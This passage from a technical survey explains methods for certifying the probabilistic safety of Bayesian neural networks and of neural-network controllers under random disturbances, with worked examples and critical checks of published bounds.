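Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, study the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe on a whole set of inputs. Let T be that set, for example all images close to a given one, and let S be the set of outputs that meet the property. Then

P_safe = P(f(x) lies in S for every x in T),

where only the weights of f are random. The inputs in T have no distribution, so an adversary may choose among them, and a single bad input makes a network count as unsafe.

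This quantity is also called probabilistic robustness. Decision robustness concerns the averaged prediction of all the networks. In regression, this is the mean output. In classification, the softmax function first turns each network's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the predicted class is the one with the highest average.

A Bayesian network can have either kind of robustness without the other. Suppose networks with 90% of the posterior probability give the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.51 on all of T, and the rest give it 0. Then P_safe is 0.9, but the average probability of the correct class is 0.459, so the averaged prediction is wrong. Now suppose there are 100 equally likely networks and each misclassifies a different image in T. P_safe is 0, although at least 99 of the networks are right about any given image and their averaged prediction is probably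 right too.

Wicker and colleagues state that if S requires an output above a positive number a, the average output is at least a times P_safe. This is true of softmax probabilities, but it can fail when outputs may be negative, because a few networks with very negative outputs can pull down the average.

Decision robustness is the relevant question if the system averages the outputs of many networks drawn from the posterior. If the system draws a single network and keeps it, P_safe is the probability that this network is safe, though one could also verify that network directly.

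### Putting boxes around weights

The 2020 method treats P_safe as the posterior probability of the set of weight vectors that give safe networks. The posterior probability of any collection of weights proved safe is therefore a lower bound on P_safe.

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior.
2. Put a box around it by allowing each weight to vary by a margin proportional to its spread.
3. Propagate the box of weights and the input set T through the network together.
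4. Keep the box if every possible output lies in S.
5. Repeat, then compute the posterior probability of the union of the kept boxes.

The third step differs from ordinary bound propagation because a layer now multiplies one uncertain number by another. For intervals, this is easy, since the smallest and largest values of a product wz lie at corners of the rectangle of possible pairs. Linear bounds need one more idea. If w is at least w₀ and z is at least z₀, then (w − w₀)(z − z₀) ≥ 0, and expanding gives

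wz ≥ w₀z + wz₀ − w₀z₀,

which is linear in w and z. A similar inequality bounds the product from above.

A network with one weight computes y = wx, where x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and w is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The output is safe if it is below 1.5. For w between 0.7 and 1.3, the outputs at the four corners are 0.63, 0.77, 1.17 and 1.43, so every w in this interval is safe for every x. The interval extends three standard deviations either side of the mean, which proves P_safe ≥ 0.9973. The true value is the probability that w is below 1.5/1.1 = 1.364, or 0.99986.

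The random draws only suggest where to put the boxes, so the result is a sound bound and not a confidence statement.

### Why many weights are a problem

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that the probability of a box of independent weights is a product with one factor per weight, so it shrinks exponentially as the number of weights grows. The table shows this for a box centred on the mean.

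| Independent weights | Probability of a box of ±3 standard deviations | Standard deviations needed to hold 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9973 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.067 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹¹⁷ | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹¹⁷⁴ | 5.3 |

The boxes have to be larger, because the number of boxes needed at the same size also grows exponentially. With a million weights, each side must reach about 5.3 standard deviations from the mean. A box centred on a random draw must reach about 7.5, because two independent draws of a weight differ by more than one draw differs from the mean.

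The increase from 3 to 5.3 matters because the proof must cover the case where all the weights take their worst values together. Consider a neuron with 784 inputs, all equal to 1, whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.001. Randomness in the weights typically changes its preactivation by about 0.028, since most of the errors cancel. The box allows every weight to move by 0.0053 in the same direction, which changes the preactivation by 4.2, about 150 times as much. Later layers multiply this uncertainty by their own uncertain weights.

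### The first results and a correction

The 2020 paper reports three sets of experiments. In the first, a network with 128 hidden neurons learned the curve y = x³ from 50 noisy points. The bounds on P_safe were highest where the network's prediction was flat, and they fell as the input range grew. (They also fell for the larger of two output tolerances, according to the text, but a larger tolerance makes the property easier to meet.)

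The second concerned a network with four inputs and 512 hidden neurons that advises an aircraft to climb or descend. One property requires the network to advise a fast descent throughout certain regions. Interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of 0.974 on P_safe in 136 seconds, and linear bounds gave 0.980 in 723 seconds. For two properties that forbid certain advice, both methods gave 0.9999.

The third used handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, Wicker and colleagues reported P_safe above 0.9 for more than half of 100 images. They also claimed useful bounds for networks with over a million weights.

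Batten and colleagues found an error in the code behind these figures. To combine several boxes, the code took each weight separately, computed the probability of the union of its intervals, and multiplied the results. Suppose there are two standard normal weights and two safe boxes, one where both weights lie between −1 and 0 and one where both lie between 0 and 1. Each box has probability 0.117, so the correct total is 0.233. The code would compute a probability of 0.683 that each weight lies between −1 and 1, and return 0.683² = 0.466. That includes combinations of one positive and one negative weight, which nobody has proved safe. With n weights in the same example, the error inflates the total by a factor of 2ⁿ⁻¹.

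The method is sound, as Batten and colleagues stress, but the published bounds are overestimates. They recomputed the results for handwritten digits but not for regression or collision avoidance, so those two sets of results remain unconfirmed.

### Growing the boxes

Because a fixed margin works for only some images, Batten and colleagues start with a small box around each draw and enlarge it in equal steps until the proof fails, then keep the last box for which it succeeded. With the same draws, this method can never do worse than fixed boxes of the starting size.

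The second algorithm also uses the gradient of the safety margin, which measures how the margin changes with each weight. It extends the box further in directions that increase the margin or leave it unchanged. For example, a weight feeding an inactive ReLU has no effect as long as the ReLU stays inactive, so the weight's interval can grow in both directions. On one CIFAR-10 photograph, this raised the lower bound on P_safe from 36.5% to 97.8%.

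Batten and colleagues claim that the second algorithm also never does worse than fixed boxes. The argument for the first algorithm does not apply here, because the second algorithm's first box is already larger than the fixed one and may fail where the fixed one passes. In their experiments, the second algorithm still did at least as well as fixed boxes in every case. The table gives the average lower bound on P_safe when all three methods run bound propagation the same number of times. The results for fixed boxes use the corrected code and a tuned margin.

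| Network | Input perturbation | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| Digits, 1 layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 512 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
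| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

Growing the boxes helps most in networks with one hidden layer. The fifth network is the only one in the table with more than a million weights, and no method certified anything for it. For the network with two layers of 512, the 2020 paper reported a bound within 5% of an estimate from sampled networks, but the corrected average is 22%. In the last row, the perturbation is zero, so the bound covers only the randomness of the weights. Only the last three layers of that network have random weights.

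Even these results depend on very narrow posteriors. The five digit-classification networks in the table come from the 2020 paper, and their weights have standard deviations of around 0.00001. Such a network is almost the same as one with fixed weights, so its lower bound for an image tends to be near 0% or 100%. For the network with one layer of 256 neurons, 89% of the correctly classified images had a lower bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%. Batten and colleagues also trained two networks with standard deviations of around 0.001. On the larger one, which has two layers of 150 neurons, the gradient method certified 56.4% on average, compared with 49.8% for fixed boxes.

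### Upper bounds and averaged decisions

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, add an upper bound on P_safe. One input in T that gives a bad output for every weight in a box is enough to prove the box unsafe. They look for this input with a standard adversarial attack on the drawn network, then propagate it together with the box. The bound is looser if the attack is poor, but it is still valid.

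In the one-weight example, the attack would choose x = 1.1. For w between 1.37 and 1.9, the output is then at least 1.507, so the whole box is unsafe. Its probability is 0.00011, and therefore

0.9973 ≤ P_safe ≤ 0.99989.

To bound an averaged decision, one bounds the output over each box, multiplies each bound by the box's probability, sums the results, and assumes the worst about the remaining weights. The boxes need not be safe or unsafe. Suppose the boxes hold 90% of the posterior, and the correct class has a softmax probability between 0.7 and 0.95 on all of them. The average is then at least 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and at most 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955. In regression with Gaussian weights, the outputs outside the boxes are unbounded, so this method gives no finite bound.

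The 2023 paper applies these bounds to 40 networks that give turning advice to aircraft, and divides the input space into 1.8 million regions. It reports that P_safe exceeds 0.98 in 74% of the regions and is below 0.05 in about a fifth. The networks are 92% accurate, so by these figures roughly 18% of their decisions are correct but not robust.

For two industrial regression tasks, the paper bounds how much the inputs can change before P_safe falls below 0.7. A network that predicts concrete strength is typically certified robust up to a change of 0.03 and certified unsafe from 0.06. For a network that predicts a power plant's output, the figures are about 0.18 and at most 0.32.

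The paper also tests averaged decisions on images. It reports that a digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons remains correct on average for perturbations up to 0.075. For a network that distinguishes two kinds of traffic sign, it certifies 53.8% of 250 images. That network was trained for robustness and is only 72% accurate. Without such training, it reached 98% accuracy, but nothing could be certified.

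The upper bound on the average can also test whether a network stays uncertain about images that belong to none of its classes. For 398 of 400 images of random noise, the bound guaranteed that the network would give neither kind of traffic sign a probability above 0.55, whatever small change an attacker made to the image.

However, the results for Gaussian posteriors do not follow from the stated settings. For the aircraft networks, the paper uses five boxes of ±2.5 standard deviations. Each network has more than 1,000 independent weights, so the five boxes hold at most 0.002% of the posterior and cannot prove that P_safe is above 0.98 or below 0.05. The digit classifier has about 100,000 weights, and its five boxes hold less than 10⁻⁵⁵⁰ of the posterior. By the paper's formula, the bounds on every class probability should be practically 0 and 1. The regression and traffic-sign settings have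 the same problem. The 2023 paper mentions a correction for overlapping boxes, but no such correction can increase their total probability.

This objection does not apply to the paper's results with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, where the posterior is a finite list of networks. Each box shrinks to a point with a known probability, so the number of weights no longer matters. Verification then consists of a worst-case analysis of each network on the list. It also took less time, 0.07 seconds per bound for the aircraft networks compared with 0.54.

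### Averaging one layer at a time

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, bound the averaged prediction without boxes in weight space. Their method works backwards from the output. Let V_K(z) be the average prediction, given that the last hidden layer has the values z. For each earlier layer,

V_{k−1}(z) = the average of V_k(next layer's values), given that layer k − 1 has the values z.

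At the input, V₀(x) is the average prediction for x. The recursion is exact if the weights of different layers are independent.

Each step involves the random weights of only one layer. Since z is fixed, the next preactivations are exactly Gaussian, and the formula for the mean of a rectified Gaussian from the section on moment matching applies without the error it has there. Adams and colleagues then bound the resulting function of z by linear functions for all the values z may take.

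For example, let y = v·ReLU(wx), where v and w are independent normal weights with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and x again lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The last layer contributes only the mean of v, so V₁(z) = z. The average of ReLU(wx) is x(Φ(1) + φ(1)) = 1.083x, so the average prediction lies between 0.97 and 1.20. Bounding y over all weights within three standard deviations of their means would instead give a range from −8.8 to 17.6, which still excludes weights further out.

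In deeper networks, hidden values can be arbitrarily large, and a single linear bound over an unlimited range would be very loose. The method therefore divides the range into a box that holds most of the probability and a remainder, where it relies on Gaussian tails shrinking quickly. Two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all the experiments. With a finer division, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

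Adams and colleagues compare BNN-DP with a 2021 method by Berrada and others that cuts off each weight's distribution at three or five standard deviations. That method ignores the probability beyond the cutoff, so its bounds are not sound for the full posterior. With two hidden layers of 48 neurons and a cutoff of three standard deviations, it covers only 0.1% of the posterior.

The first comparison measures the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the average prediction for a robot-arm regression task.

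| Hidden layers | Input perturbation | BNN-DP | Earlier method, cut at 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 64 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.3 |
| 2 layers of 64 | 0.001 | 0.070 | 10.8 |
| 2 layers of 256 | 0.001 | 0.968 | 2,716 |
| 3 layers of 256 | 0.0005 | 69.5 | 21.9 million |

BNN-DP does far better in every row, but a gap of 69.5 is still too wide to be very useful. On handwritten digits, it certified that the decision stays the same for perturbations up to 0.015 with one layer of 64 neurons and up to 0.0032 with three. The earlier method, with the same cut, certified perturbations up to 0.010 and 0.0016. On convolutional networks, the earlier method certified slightly larger perturbations, though without a guarantee for the full posterior.

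BNN-DP gives no information about P_safe, so it does not replace the weight boxes. Like most variational methods, it also assumes that layers are independent, although Adams and colleagues describe how to extend it to correlated layers.

### Drawing networks instead

One can also estimate P_safe by drawing networks from the posterior and verifying each with an ordinary worst-case tool. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) takes this approach, with the estimate's error and confidence level fixed in advance. It tests fully connected and convolutional networks on handwritten digits and traffic signs.

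The formulas from the section on sampling apply, with a drawn network in place of a drawn input. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 drawn networks are enough to estimate P_safe to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If 299 drawn networks are all safe, P_safe is at least 99% with the same confidence. Neither sample size depends on how many weights the network has. If the tool cannot decide whether some of the networks are safe, counting them as unsafe still gives a valid lower limit on P_safe.

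In 2023, Wicker and colleagues argued that such statements may not be good enough for safety-critical uses. But raising the confidence to a very high level takes only a few times as many drawn networks, just as it does with drawn inputs. For a posterior with hundreds of thousands of weights, drawing networks seems a better use of computing time than computing weight boxes, which may certify nothing.

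### Which posterior the certificate concerns

All these guarantees apply only to the distribution given to the verifier, which is usually the variational approximation q. The true posterior may be wider than q. In the one-weight example, if the true standard deviation were 0.2 instead of 0.1, P_safe would be 0.966, below the certified 0.9973.

Variational inference tends to make the posterior too narrow when it treats correlated weights as independent. If the true posterior of two weights is Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, the independent Gaussian that minimises the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence has standard deviations only 0.44 times the true ones. A narrower distribution is easier to certify, so a poor approximation can make a network look safer than it would under the true posterior.

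Even the exact posterior depends on the prior and on the assumption that the training data represent the conditions of use. Given those assumptions, a P_safe of 0.99 measures how confident one should be in the weights. It does not mean that 1% of inputs lead to violations.

A robust prediction may also be wrong. In their tests on handwritten digits, Wicker and colleagues required the class to match the averaged prediction for the original image, whatever the true digit was. A misclassified image could therefore still receive a high P_safe.

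## Neural network controllers under random disturbances

Unlike the networks in the problems so far, which run once per random input, a controller runs repeatedly, and each output affects its later inputs. The goal of verification is then to determine how likely the system is to ever enter an unsafe state, or to do so within a given number of steps. One can follow the distribution forwards in time, divide the states into cells and work backwards, or look for a single function that bounds the probability. All three can give sound bounds in principle, but only for the assumed model of the system and its disturbances.

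### The closed loop

The state s describes the system at one step, for example by the positions and speeds of two cars. The controller network f reads the state and returns a command u = f(s). The plant, as control engineers call the system under control, then moves to a new state

s′ = g(s, u, w),

where w is a random disturbance, drawn afresh at every step.

Let pₖ(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from s. If s is unsafe, this probability is 1. Otherwise p₀(s) = 0, and

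pₖ₊₁(s) = the average of pₖ(s′) over the disturbance.

Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, prove this recursion for a general class of random processes that includes loops with a network controller. They also prove that pₖ(s) rises to the probability of ever becoming unsafe as k grows. The recursion is exact, but it requires the values of pₖ at infinitely many states.

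In a small steering example, s is a vehicle's offset from the middle of its lane, in decimetres. The controller has two ReLUs and returns ½ReLU(−s) − ½ReLU(s), which equals −s/2. Wind adds a standard normal disturbance, so

s′ = s/2 + w.

The vehicle starts in the middle, and an offset of more than 4 to either side is unsafe.

### What repetition adds

The variance of the offset is 1 after one step and 1.25 after two, and it approaches 4/3. The probability of being unsafe at a given step therefore rises from 0.00006 to 0.00053. The controller limits this growth by halving the old offset at each step. Without the controller, the variance would grow by 1 at every step.

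By the union bound, the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the violation probabilities at each step. A probability of 0.001 per step gives at most 0.1 over 100 steps, regardless of how the steps depend on each other. In the steering example, the sum over ten steps is 0.0046. The true probability is lower, about 0.0044, because the sum counts a run twice if it is unsafe at two steps.

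If disturbances are independent of the past and the probability of a violation at the next step is at most 0.001 from every safe state, the probability of any violation in 100 steps is at most 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095. This is because a system that is still safe stays safe for one more step with probability at least 0.999, whatever happened before. Independent violations with probability 0.001 per step would give the same value, but the bound doesn't require violations to be independent. They usually aren't, because each state depends on the last.

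Such a bound can be very loose. In the steering example, the worst safe offset is 4, from which the next step is unsafe with probability 0.023. Over ten steps this gives a bound of 0.206, almost 50 times the true probability, because the calculation places the vehicle at this worst offset before every step.

Disturbances at different steps may also depend on each other. If a steady side wind gives w the same value at every step, the offset approaches 2w. The probability of becoming unsafe within ten steps is then 0.045, ten times as high as when the disturbances are drawn independently at each step.

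Running the controller repeatedly also makes the computation larger. With three disturbances per step, 100 steps involve 300 random variables. A controller with 100 ReLUs that runs for 50 steps has as many on-off patterns as a single network with 5,000 ReLUs.

### Probabilistic stars in a control loop

ProbStar extends to a closed loop if the plant is linear, meaning that the next state is s′ = As + Bu, where s is the current state, u is the command, and A and B are fixed matrices. In a probabilistic star, the state is a linear function of random coefficients α. The controller splits the star into several, and on each of them the command is a linear function of the same α. The next state is therefore also linear in α, so it forms another probabilistic star. If the state has centre c and basis vectors vᵢ, and the command has centre c′ and basis vectors vᵢ′, the next star has centre Ac + Bc′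 and basis vectors Avᵢ + Bvᵢ′.

This tracks how the command depends on the state. Each new disturbance adds a coefficient. If the initial offset in the steering example is a random α₀, the next two offsets are α₀/2 + α₁ and α₀/4 + α₁/2 + α₂. But the controller's ReLUs switch at zero, so each star can split in two at every step. After ten steps there could be 1,024 stars, even though the loop as a whole is linear.

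The star tool StarV also checks properties about the order and duration of events. Users write these properties in ProbStar Temporal Logic, whose basic conditions are linear inequalities on the state. Users can combine these conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and with "next", "always" and "eventually" over a bounded number of steps.

A formula is evaluated on one trace, the sequence of stars that results from one choice at every split. Each condition at each step is a linear inequality on α. "Always" puts the inequalities for several steps into one star, while "eventually" produces a separate star for every step, and the property holds if α lies in at least one of them. In general, a formula becomes a union of stars S₁, …, Sₙ.

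These stars can overlap, so adding up their probabilities may count some runs several times. The inclusion–exclusion formula corrects for this. For two stars,

P(S₁ or S₂) = P(S₁) + P(S₂) − P(S₁ and S₂),

and for n stars it has 2ⁿ − 1 terms. Tran gives a simple lower bound, the probability of the most probable star. The sum of the probabilities is an upper bound.

### Cruise control

Tran applies the logic to a car whose network controller should keep a distance of at least 10 + 1.4v from the car in front, where v is its own speed. The formula describes a failure in which the distance is too short at some step between 0 and T and stays too short for the next five steps. Tran explains the formula in words with an "if–then" statement, but the formula joins its two parts with "and". For T = 20, the failure can start at any of 21 steps, so inclusion–exclusion has about two million terms for a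 single trace.

| T | Probability of a lasting failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.37 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.41 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 0.01902 to 0.01907 |
| 30 | 0.0121 to 0.0125 |

The last two rows cannot both be right for the same system and initial distribution. Every trajectory that fails in this way by step 20 has also done so by step 30, so the probability cannot decrease. The intervals are far too narrow to explain the difference. Possible explanations include inaccurate integration, stars missing from the total, and different settings for the two computations.

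In a second cruise-control experiment in the StarV paper, Tran and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one, NeuroSymbolic. NeuroSymbolic turns the problem into analyzing a large feedforward network and computes by how much the property holds or fails.

| Steps | Probability that the property holds | ProbStar time | NeuroSymbolic time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9512 | 1.8 s | 13.5 s |
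| 20 | 0.9512 | 5.9 s | 76.0 s |
| 30 | 0.9512 | 9.1 s | 137.2 s |
| 50 | 0.9512 | 29.0 s | 356.7 s |

ProbStar was 8 to 15 times faster. NeuroSymbolic's margins were all positive, between 24 and 48, so the property holds for every initial state in the set. The constant probability, 0.9512, equals the probability that four independent normal variables all lie within 2.5 standard deviations of their means, so it is probably just the probability of the truncated initial set. If so, the missing 0.0488 belongs to initial states outside the set, and the analysis found no violations.

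In both experiments, the randomness appears to lie only in the initial state. Neither source describes disturbances at later steps, which would add coefficients and make the integrals harder. StarV has handled nine linear systems with up to 10,000 dimensions, but none of them includes a neural network.

The restriction to linear plants matters for cruise control. In earlier work with the worst-case tool NNV, Tran and colleagues trained a controller with five layers of 20 ReLUs on a linear model of the car. The controller worked quite well with that model but was unsafe in every verification problem with the nonlinear model. They warn that the simulated plant always differs from the real one. A violation probability computed for the linear model could therefore be far too low for the real car.

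### Cells and backward recursion

The exact recursion becomes computable if we replace the infinitely many states with a finite number of cells. Abate and colleagues count such abstractions among the established methods for random processes. With a network controller, the method goes as follows:

1. Divide the safe states into cells, and treat all unsafe states as one more cell.
2. Use bound propagation to bound the controller's output over each cell.
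3. Bound the probability of moving from each cell to every other cell, for all starting points in the cell.
4. Give the unsafe cell the value 1 and the others 0. Apply the recursion k times, once with the least favourable probabilities and once with the most favourable.

The third step produces an interval Markov model, in which every transition has a lower and an upper probability. The fourth turns it into sound bounds on the probability of becoming unsafe within k steps.

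In the steering example, for the cell of offsets s from 1 to 2, the average next offset is s/2, which lies between 0.5 and 1. The next offset therefore falls between 0 and 1 with probability 0.341 to 0.383. If the state and the command are bounded separately, as [1, 2] and [−1, −0.5], the bounds on the average next offset widen to [0, 1.5], and the lower bound on the probability drops to 0.242. A linear relaxation avoids this because it expresses the command in terms of the state.

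The probabilities that leave a cell must add up to 1, so they cannot all take their worst values. Suppose that three cells have these values and transition probabilities:

| Next cell | Value | Transition probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Near the edge | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Near the middle | 0 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The lower limits add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to distribute. The least favourable choice gives as much as possible to the unsafe cell, then to the cell near the edge. The probabilities become 0.15, 0.35 and 0.5, and the new value is 0.15 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.22. Distributing the 0.25 in the reverse order gives 0.10.

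For the steering example, we can use eight cells of width 1. The worst starting point in each cell is its outer edge and the best is its inner edge, so we can insert these directly into the recursion. The probability of becoming unsafe within ten steps is between 0.0020 and 0.0150 for every start in the innermost cells. The true value for a start in the middle is 0.0044. Smaller cells would narrow the bounds because the two edges of each cell would give more similar probabilities.

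The number of cells again grows exponentially with the dimension. A cruise-control model with six state variables and ten ranges for each would have a million cells and a trillion possible transitions. However, a longer horizon only requires repeating the last step, and the method never needs a joint distribution of the disturbances at different time steps.

The same recursion solves reach-avoid problems, in which the system must reach a target without becoming unsafe first. The target has the value 1 and the unsafe cell 0. If a Bayesian neural network predicts the plant's next state, the transition probabilities must also account for the network's random weights. Posterior weight boxes can supply the bounds. However, the recursion assumes that the network draws new weights at every step. If a single unknown set of weights describes the plant, the resulting errors persist throughout the run,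 like the steady side wind.

### A function that bounds the probability

The last approach needs neither a joint distribution over many steps nor a recursion. It looks for a function V of the state with three properties:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the average of V at the next step is at most its current value.

Such a function is called a supermartingale certificate, or stochastic barrier function. Its value at the initial state s₀ is an upper bound on the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe.

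To see why, stop each run as soon as it becomes unsafe and leave it in that state. By the third property, the average of V over all runs never increases, so after any number of steps it is at most V(s₀). The runs that have become unsafe contribute at least their own probability to this average, because V is at least 1 there. The other runs contribute at least zero. Therefore

P(unsafe within k steps) ≤ V(s₀).

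The right side does not depend on k, so the bound also holds for the limit, the probability of ever becoming unsafe.

Suppose a braking controller changes the gap between two cars by one unit per step. The gap grows with probability 0.6 and shrinks with probability 0.4. The cars collide at gap 0, and the manoeuvre ends safely at gap 5. Starting from gap 3, the exact probability of a collision is 40/211, or about 0.190.

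The linear function V(d) = 1 − d/5 is a valid certificate. On average the gap d grows by 0.2, so V falls by 0.04 per step. It gives a bound of 0.4 from gap 3. Adding one ReLU allows a better certificate,

V(d) = (5 − d)/8 + (5/32)·ReLU(2.4 − d),

which gives 0.25. At gap 2, for instance, V is 0.4375. The next value is 0.25 with probability 0.6 and 0.71875 with probability 0.4, and the average is again 0.4375. With two ReLUs, the best certificate gives the exact answer, 0.190.

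### Training a certificate and checking it

Earlier symbolic methods assume that V is linear or polynomial, as Abate and colleagues note. They use a neural network for V instead, and find it by alternating between training and proof:

1. Choose a sample of states.
2. Train V to satisfy the conditions at these states while making the resulting probability bound as small as possible.
3. Ask an SMT solver whether any state at all breaks a condition.
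4. If the solver finds one, add it to the sample and return to the second step. If it proves that none exists, V is a valid certificate.

In the braking example, suppose the sample contains every gap except 2. Training might then produce V(d) = ReLU(1 − d/2), which meets all the conditions at the sampled gaps. Its value at gap 3 is 0, which would imply that a collision from there is impossible. But at gap 2 the current value is 0 and the average next value is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the solver would return gap 2 as a counterexample.

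A failed training attempt cannot make the bound wrong, because a certificate is accepted only if it is proved valid. Training and proof need different calculations of the certificate's average next value. During training, one version of the method estimates this average from samples, while a "program-aware" version puts information about the model into the training objective. Both versions use a symbolic expression for the proof.

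Abate and colleagues compared their certificates with linear ones from a symbolic method. The program-aware version gave smaller or comparable probability bounds on the existing benchmarks. The version that estimates averages from samples matched the symbolic method in over half the cases. Both versions also handled models that the symbolic method could not. These benchmarks are probabilistic programs and random dynamical models, and the network serves as the certificate. The results therefore show the value of flexible certificates, but not how well the method works for large network controllers.

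With a network controller, the proof has to cover two networks at once, because the next value is V(g(s, f(s), w)). Bound propagation is an alternative to the solver. This method divides the safe states into boxes and the disturbances into intervals of known probability. For each box, it computes an upper bound on the next value over every interval, then averages these bounds, weighted by the interval probabilities. If the average is no larger than a lower bound on V over the box, the third property holds there. The outermost intervals need separate treatment if the disturbance has no largest value.

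Such a check works only if the certificate leaves some slack, because the bounds over a box are never perfectly tight. The certificate with one ReLU leaves none at gaps 2 and 3, where the average next value equals the current one. For continuous states, training should therefore aim for an average next value clearly below the current one, although this makes the probability bound slightly larger.

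### Disturbances that never stop

The steering example shows a limit of the method. The wind keeps blowing and a normal variable has no largest value, so the vehicle will eventually leave the safe range with probability 1. Any valid certificate must therefore be at least 1 everywhere, which makes it useless. The probability that the vehicle has left the safe range reaches one half after roughly 1,400 steps.

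For a fixed number of steps T, we can relax the third property and let the average of V rise by at most c per step. The same argument then gives

P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ V(s₀) + cT.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of V. For V(s) = s²/16, the average next value is s²/64 + 1/16, so c = 1/16 is enough and the bound over ten steps is 0.625. The function exp(0.3(s² − 16)) grows much faster near the edge. Its value starts at 0.0082 and rises by at most 0.0048 per step on average, so the bound over ten steps is 0.056.

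Here are the bounds from all the approaches for ten steps of the steering example:

| Approach | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution at each step, then union bound | 0.0005 | 0.0046 |
| Eight cells and backward recursion | 0.0020 | 0.0150 |
| Exponential certificate | 0 | 0.056 |
| Worst safe state at every step | 0 | 0.206 |
| Quadratic certificate | 0 | 0.625 |

The forward approach gives the lowest upper bound because the loop is linear and the distribution stays exactly normal. A real controller would split the distribution into many pieces or require an approximation. The cells give the best lower bound, while a certificate of this kind provides none. Certificates are most attractive when the state has too many dimensions for cells, or when the question concerns all future time and the system eventually comes to rest.

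### Plant, noise and measurement

A bound for a closed loop depends on three assumptions beyond those needed for a single run of the network, and a small error in any of them can accumulate from step to step.

The plant model must be correct. If the vehicle responds to steering only 60% as strongly as the model predicts, the next offset is 0.7s + w instead of 0.5s + w. The long-run probability of being unsafe at a given step rises from 0.0005 to 0.0043, a factor of eight. All three approaches can allow for such errors by treating the plant's parameters as intervals and bounding the next state over all values in those intervals, but this loosens the result.

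The recursion and the certificates also require disturbances that are independent of the past, given the current state. Gusts that last for several steps violate this assumption. The usual remedy is to include the current wind in the state, so that only its random changes count as disturbances. This adds dimensions to the state and requires a model of how the wind changes.

The controller in these examples receives the true state. If its measurement of the offset has an independent standard normal error, the command passes half of that error to the vehicle. The long-run probability per step then rises from 0.0005 to 0.0019. A controller that smooths its measurements over time has a memory, which must also be part of the state. Camera errors can be harder to model because they depend on the scene and may persist while it stays the same.

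Sampling whole runs avoids most of the mathematical restrictions. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues point out that their sample-size formulas also apply to a dynamical system with a network in the loop. Each sample is a complete simulated run, which may include a nonlinear plant, gusts that persist across steps, and camera errors. For the steering example, 10,000 runs would typically estimate the ten-step violation probability to within about 0.0013 at 95% confidence. The runs must be independent of each other, but the steps within a run need not be.
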